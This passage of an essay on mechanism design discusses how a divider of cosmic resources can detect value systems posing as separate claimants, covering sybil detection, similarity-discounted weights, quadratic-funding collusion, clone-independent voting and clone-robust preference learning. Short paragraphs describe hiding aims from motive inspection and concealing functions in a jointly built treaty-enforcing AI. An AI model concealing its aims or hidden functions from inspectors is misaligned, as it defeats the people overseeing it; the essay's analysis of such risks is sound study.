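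Conitzer and Yokoo describe a way to look for common origin in a social network. Anyone can create a thousand accounts and link them to one another, but it is hard to get established users to link to them. False accounts therefore tend to have very few links to the rest of the network. The members of a monastery or a remote colony would also have few outside links, because they mostly know each other. A party that can befriend or pay outsiders can evade the method, and Conitzer and Yokoo add that even a few false names may be enough to profit.

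Similar reports are another clue. In climate science, similar model outputs reveal shared origins quite well. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) compared the simulated temperature and air pressure patterns of 33 climate models, many of which share code, and correctly grouped the models that a "family tree" of their development showed to be related. But climate modellers had no reason to disguise their models, whereas a value system can have its representatives submit slightly different reports. Honest rivals can also submit the same report, as the temple-builder and the hedonist did when both valued every star equally.

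Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, worry that two independent models may become alike because both approach the truth, and that discounting them for their similarity would then be unfair. This worry doesn't apply to a division among value systems. If two peoples arrive at the same aim separately, there is still only one aim, so counting them as one value system is correct unless shares are supposed to reflect how many minds independently found the aim convincing.

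Representatives' behaviour is harder to fake than their reports of what they value. The divider could also ask a third party whether it cares which of two representatives gets a star. If it doesn't, the two may share a value system, or they may have different values that the third party considers equally pointless. For example, a hedonist may not care which god a temple is built for, even though the builders do.

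It seems better to ask the claimants themselves, but allies can pose as rivals. If A and A′ are allies, A doesn't mind which of them gets a star, so it loses nothing by insisting on having the star itself. The divider has to penalize this pretence, for example by offering A a choice between one star for itself and two for A′. An ally that poses as a rival then loses its cause a star. Yet a claimant that values a star held by A′ at 60 percent of one of its own would also choose the two, since they are worth 1.2 to it, and the divider would wrongly merge them. The divider can make fewer of these mistakes by offering A′ less, but that also reduces the penalty for cheating. An offer of 1.01 stars would avoid nearly all the mistakes, but an ally posing as a rival would then lose its cause only a hundredth of a star.

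The gain from cheating is also large. Two allies who pass as separate value systems against a single rival get an extra sixth of the total, or about 670 million of the 4 billion galaxies. Questions about a few stars would therefore not deter anyone.

Direct inspection of motives might avoid these games. Bostrom and Shulman expect it to become feasible for AI systems eventually, and perhaps for humans too. An inspector could still count rivals as sharing a value system if their motives match but their beliefs differ. For example, two minds may both want to honour the true god but disagree about which god that is. The inspector could also mistake two selfish collectors for allies because they run identical code, even though each wants galaxies for itself.

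Someone could rewrite a representative's aims before the inspection and restore them afterwards. To prevent this, the divider would have to forbid later changes or keep inspecting forever. An inspector may also miss aims hidden in a mind cleverer than their own. Bostrom and Shulman note a similar risk when rival powers jointly build an AI system to enforce a treaty, since the less sophisticated power may overlook functions that the other has concealed in it.

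### Why sharp groups fail

If the divider treats any two representatives that differ as separate value systems, a value system could get its representatives counted separately by giving them small differences, even when the divider has good evidence. The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin had a similar problem. It subsidizes donations to public projects and pays more when many separate people donate, so it wanted to treat donors who act together as one. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, report that Gitcoin experimented with grouping donors only if they had given to exactly the same set of projects. With 20 projects, there are just over a million possible sets. Conspirators who all want to fund one project can each give it a large sum and add a few cents for a different selection of others, which puts each of them alone in a group. Gitcoin dropped the scheme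 for this reason.

Temple-builders could do the same by having each representative set aside a billionth of its share for a different minor cause.

Treating similar claimants as one doesn't help much. If the divider merges claimants that differ by less than 10 percent, allies will arrange to differ by 11 percent. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) studies social media campaigns that use AI to write thousands of versions of one claim, from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments. It concludes that no threshold can reliably separate duplicates from independent posts.

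A threshold also works poorly when value systems form a chain of small differences. Builders of round temples may be close to builders of slightly flattened ones, who are close to builders of even flatter ones, and so on until the temples are square. The divider must either merge the whole chain, which puts rivals together, or cut it somewhere and separate neighbours who hardly differ.

### Discounting by similarity

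The alternative is to give similar claimants less weight each, by an amount that grows with their similarity. Let similarity run from 0, for claimants with nothing in common, to 1, for claimants with identical aims. A and A′ have similarity s, and B is unlike both. If A and A′ each get a weight of 1/(1 + s) and B gets a weight of 1, the pair's share of the total is

2/(1 + s) ÷ (2/(1 + s) + 1) = 2/(3 + s).

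| Similarity of A and A′ | Weight of each | Share of the pair | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 51.3 percent | 48.7 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 57.1 percent | 42.9 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 64.5 percent | 35.5 percent |
| 0 | 1 | 66.7 percent | 33.3 percent |

Representatives can still gain by pretending to differ, but a small pretence now brings only a small gain. Identical representatives who pass for 90 percent similar gain 1.3 percentage points, whereas they would gain the full 16.7 if representatives were sorted into sharp groups.

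Adding more variants doesn't help much either. If k variants have similarity s to one another, each has a weight of 1/(1 + (k − 1)s), and their combined weight never exceeds 1/s. At a similarity of 0.9, their share against B stays below 52.6 percent however many there are. But if they can lower their measured similarity to 0.1, the limit rises to 91 percent.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a similar limit for a method that averages over many thresholds. Suppose A and A′ differ by a tenth of the largest threshold, and B differs from both by more than the largest threshold. A and A′ count as separate groups at a tenth of the thresholds and as one group at the rest. If all thresholds have equal weight, the average combined share of A and A′ is 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/2, or 51.7 percent. The proof covers any number of near-copies, and an attacker can exceed the limit only by making the copies dissimilar.

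The weights in the table also solve an equation from geometry. According to *Scalably computing metric magnitude* (2026), each point's weight, plus the weight of every other point multiplied by its similarity to that point, must equal 1. For A, 1/(1 + s) + s/(1 + s) = 1. The weights add up to an "effective number of points", which in this example rises from 2 to 3 as A and A′ grow apart. *The magnitude of metric spaces* (2010) traces the idea to Solow and Polasky, who used it to count species while allowing for how similar they are.

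This weighting penalizes moderates. Suppose M has a similarity of 0.5 to both A and C, who have a similarity of 0.25 to each other. The equation then gives A and C weights of 2/3 and M a weight of 1/3, so M gets 20 percent of the total and the other two get 40 percent each. Even if M's views are sincere, it gets half as much as A or C because it resembles both.

Under equal shares per group, a value system could profit from a sincere variant of itself. Graded weights fix this flaw, but only if the divider correctly measures s, the value A places on a star held by its variant A′ relative to a star of its own. In that case, if A′ joins the division, A values the result at (1 + s)/(3 + s), which is never more than the half it would have had alone against B. With s at 0.8, the result is worth 47 percent to A, whereas equal shares for three groups would be worth 60 percent.

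Claimants can also fake similarity. If B sends an impostor who claims to have the same aims as A, then A and the impostor each get a weight of 1/2, and B's side collects 75 percent. With nine impostors, A would keep only 5 percent. The divider could prevent this by making every claimant use its share for the aims it declared, because B's impostors would then have to build A's temples.

### Duplicate voters and duplicate options

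Several fields already use discounts of this kind. Some discount duplicate voters, the closer parallel to extra representatives, and others discount duplicate options that a fixed set of voters compares.

Climate scientists usually average the projections of different models, giving each model one vote. Knutti and colleagues instead divide each model's weight by 1 plus the sum of its similarities to the others, so two identical models get half a vote each. They also give more weight to models that match observations. For Arctic sea ice, the weighted projections were less spread out and showed a faster decline, but changing how strongly the scheme discounted similarity had little effect.

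Someone also has to decide how similar representatives must be to count as sharing a value system. Brunner and colleagues point out that models get equal weights whether the scheme treats them all as independent or all as copies. They find a setting in between from repeated runs of the same model, which differ only by chance. A divider could likewise learn from known copies how much copies normally differ.

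Crowdfunding is the best real-money test. Under quadratic funding, the method Gitcoin used, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One donor who gives 100 dollars produces 100 dollars of funding, while a hundred donors who give a dollar each produce 10,000 dollars, before the platform scales the subsidies to fit its budget. One person can imitate the hundred donors by splitting 100 dollars across a hundred accounts.

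In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, treats the subsidy as a sum of payments for pairs of donors. He multiplies each pair's payment by M/(M + T), where T measures how much the two give to the same projects and M is a constant. If two conspirators each give 10,000 dollars to a fake project, the original subsidy is 20,000 dollars. With M set to 100, it drops to about 198 dollars.

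A group of k conspirators can extract at most k(k − 1)M. If M is 100 dollars, that is 200 dollars for two accounts and 990,000 dollars for a hundred. The discount therefore limits the gain from each pair but still rewards anyone who can add accounts cheaply.

A reader objected that people who care about the climate and independently fund the same projects would also lose subsidies. Buterin conceded that the rule discriminates against strong shared preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they can already coordinate. Another reader noticed that two conspirators could each persuade innocent people to fund a different fake project. The discount wouldn't apply to the conspirators because they would never donate to the same project.

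Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, found that Buterin's rule fails their formal test of resistance to collusion. They proposed another that passes, and observed that harmless and harmful coordination look the same mathematically. Gitcoin later adopted a similar rule, described by Miller, Weyl and Kanich, that rewards agreement between groups rather than between individuals. For each pair of groups, the rule counts only donors who belong to one and not the other, multiplies the two groups' donations, and takes the square root. Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group.

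Since late 2023, organisers have used this rule, alone or blended with the old one, in 32 of 38 funding rounds, which distributed about 4 million dollars. All eight organisers whom Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed thought it distributed money better. One complained that it penalises donors who reach the same judgement independently. An earlier version had stronger guarantees against large groups, but it discounted any two donors with an indirect connection. Nearly all donors were indirectly connected, so the projects received almost equal amounts. A similarity discount for value systems could fail in the same way, because most value systems have something in common.

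Research on duplicate options began with elections. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones, meaning options that every voter ranks next to each other. Adding a clone should not change whether the other options win or lose. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, fails this test. Suppose sixty voters prefer plan X to plan Y and forty prefer Y, so X wins by 60 points to 40. If Y's supporters add a copy that everyone ranks just below Y, then Y wins by 140 points to 120.

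Tideman's independence of clones condition does not protect against extra voters. With only two options, majority rule meets the condition, yet either side can win by adding enough supporters.

It also stops working when the clones are not exact. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that every rule that follows the majority between two options fails if the definition of clones allows even slight differences. Suppose 50 voters rank both X and its near-copy Y above Z, 50 rank both below Z, and one ranks Y above Z and Z above X. Y beats Z by one vote if X is removed, but Z beats X by one vote if Y is removed. The winner therefore depends on which of the two is removed, even though 100 of the 101 voters treat them as clones.

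*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies near-duplicates in the data that developers use to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm learns a score for every answer from their choices. The duplicates are answers, not the people who judge them. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of one answer can change the scores substantially under the standard method. In an experiment with descriptions of Paris, a language model played judges who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance scored highest at first, but art scored highest after the experimenters added near-duplicates.

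Their remedy weights each answer by the portion of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. With these weights, the scores in the Paris experiment barely changed. But the method would be unfair to claimants. In one of their illustrations, adding a near-copy of an answer cuts the original's weight from 0.375 to 0.025, while the near-copy gets 0.395. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the method for giving very different weights to nearly identical items. They propose rules that avoid this, though somebody still has to supply the measure of distance.

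### Making the difference real

A value system can pass even a perfect test if it really changes some of its representatives. Suppose a movement wants round temples and alters A′ until it sincerely wants square ones. A′ then spends its share on square temples, which the movement values at only a fraction q of round ones. Under equal shares per group, with B as the only rival, the movement gains from the change whenever q is more than a half. The same threshold applies to a false creed that the divider forces its owner to honour.

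Graded weights make this harder. The pair's share is then worth (1 + q)/(3 + s) to the movement, which is more than a half only if 1 − s, the difference the divider measures, is more than twice 1 − q, the movement's loss. If the movement values square temples at 95 percent of round ones, it gains only if the divider rates the two aims as less than 90 percent similar. At a rating of 50 percent, the movement's result would be worth 55.7 percent.

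Value systems would therefore look for changes that seem large to the divider but matter little to them. Berriaud and colleagues want the measure of distance to be transparent and generally agreed, which is sensible for a news feed. In a division of the universe, publishing the measure would also show every value system which changes to make.

A movement can sometimes change its representatives' values without giving up anything it wants. Suppose it wants half its stars for temples and half for gardens. It turns half its representatives into pure temple-builders and the rest into pure gardeners, each of whom considers the other project worthless. An accurate test would find two value systems with nothing in common. Against one rival, they would together get two thirds of the stars, half of them for temples and half for gardens, which is the mixture the movement wanted. Only their common origin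 would reveal the scheme, and a divider who merged them for that reason would also have to merge copies that had come to disagree without any such plan.

The main risk to the movement is that it can't undo the change. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone who adopts new motives may no longer want to go back. If the movement later decided it needed more gardens, the temple-builders would refuse to help.

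### Would allies declare themselves?

Representatives who share a value system usually know it, so the divider could simply ask them. Miller, Weyl and Kanich leave open how to get honest answers from people who choose their own groups. Whether allies answer honestly depends largely on how merging would change their joint share. Equal shares per group discourage honesty, because allies who admit that they are one group give up a share. Graded weights also discourage it, because the joint share of A and A′ falls from two thirds to a half as they admit to being more alike. Asking B is no better, because B's share rises from a third to a half as A and A′ seem more alike, which gives B a reason to exaggerate their similarity.

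The halving rule for cake-cutting makes merging safe, since two allies lose nothing by it and three or more gain. If three of four names merge, for example, their total share rises from three eighths to a half. But three rivals who trusted each other could also pose as allies and divide the half privately, so one could no longer tell from the declared groups which representatives share values.

A rule removes the reason to lie in either direction only if it gives claimants the same total whether they claim jointly or separately. Ju and colleagues' theorem for claims problems shows that if such a rule also distributes everything, it must divide in proportion to an additive entitlement base, such as units on a dated register. The divider then doesn't need to know who shares whose values. Any rule that gives groups equal shares does require that knowledge, and an error in the test for shared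 values changes what everyone receives. Suppose A and A′ hold 30 units each and B holds 40. Under the additive rule, A and A′ together get 60 percent whether or not the divider thinks they share values. Under equal shares per group, they get 50 percent if the divider thinks they do and 67 percent if not.
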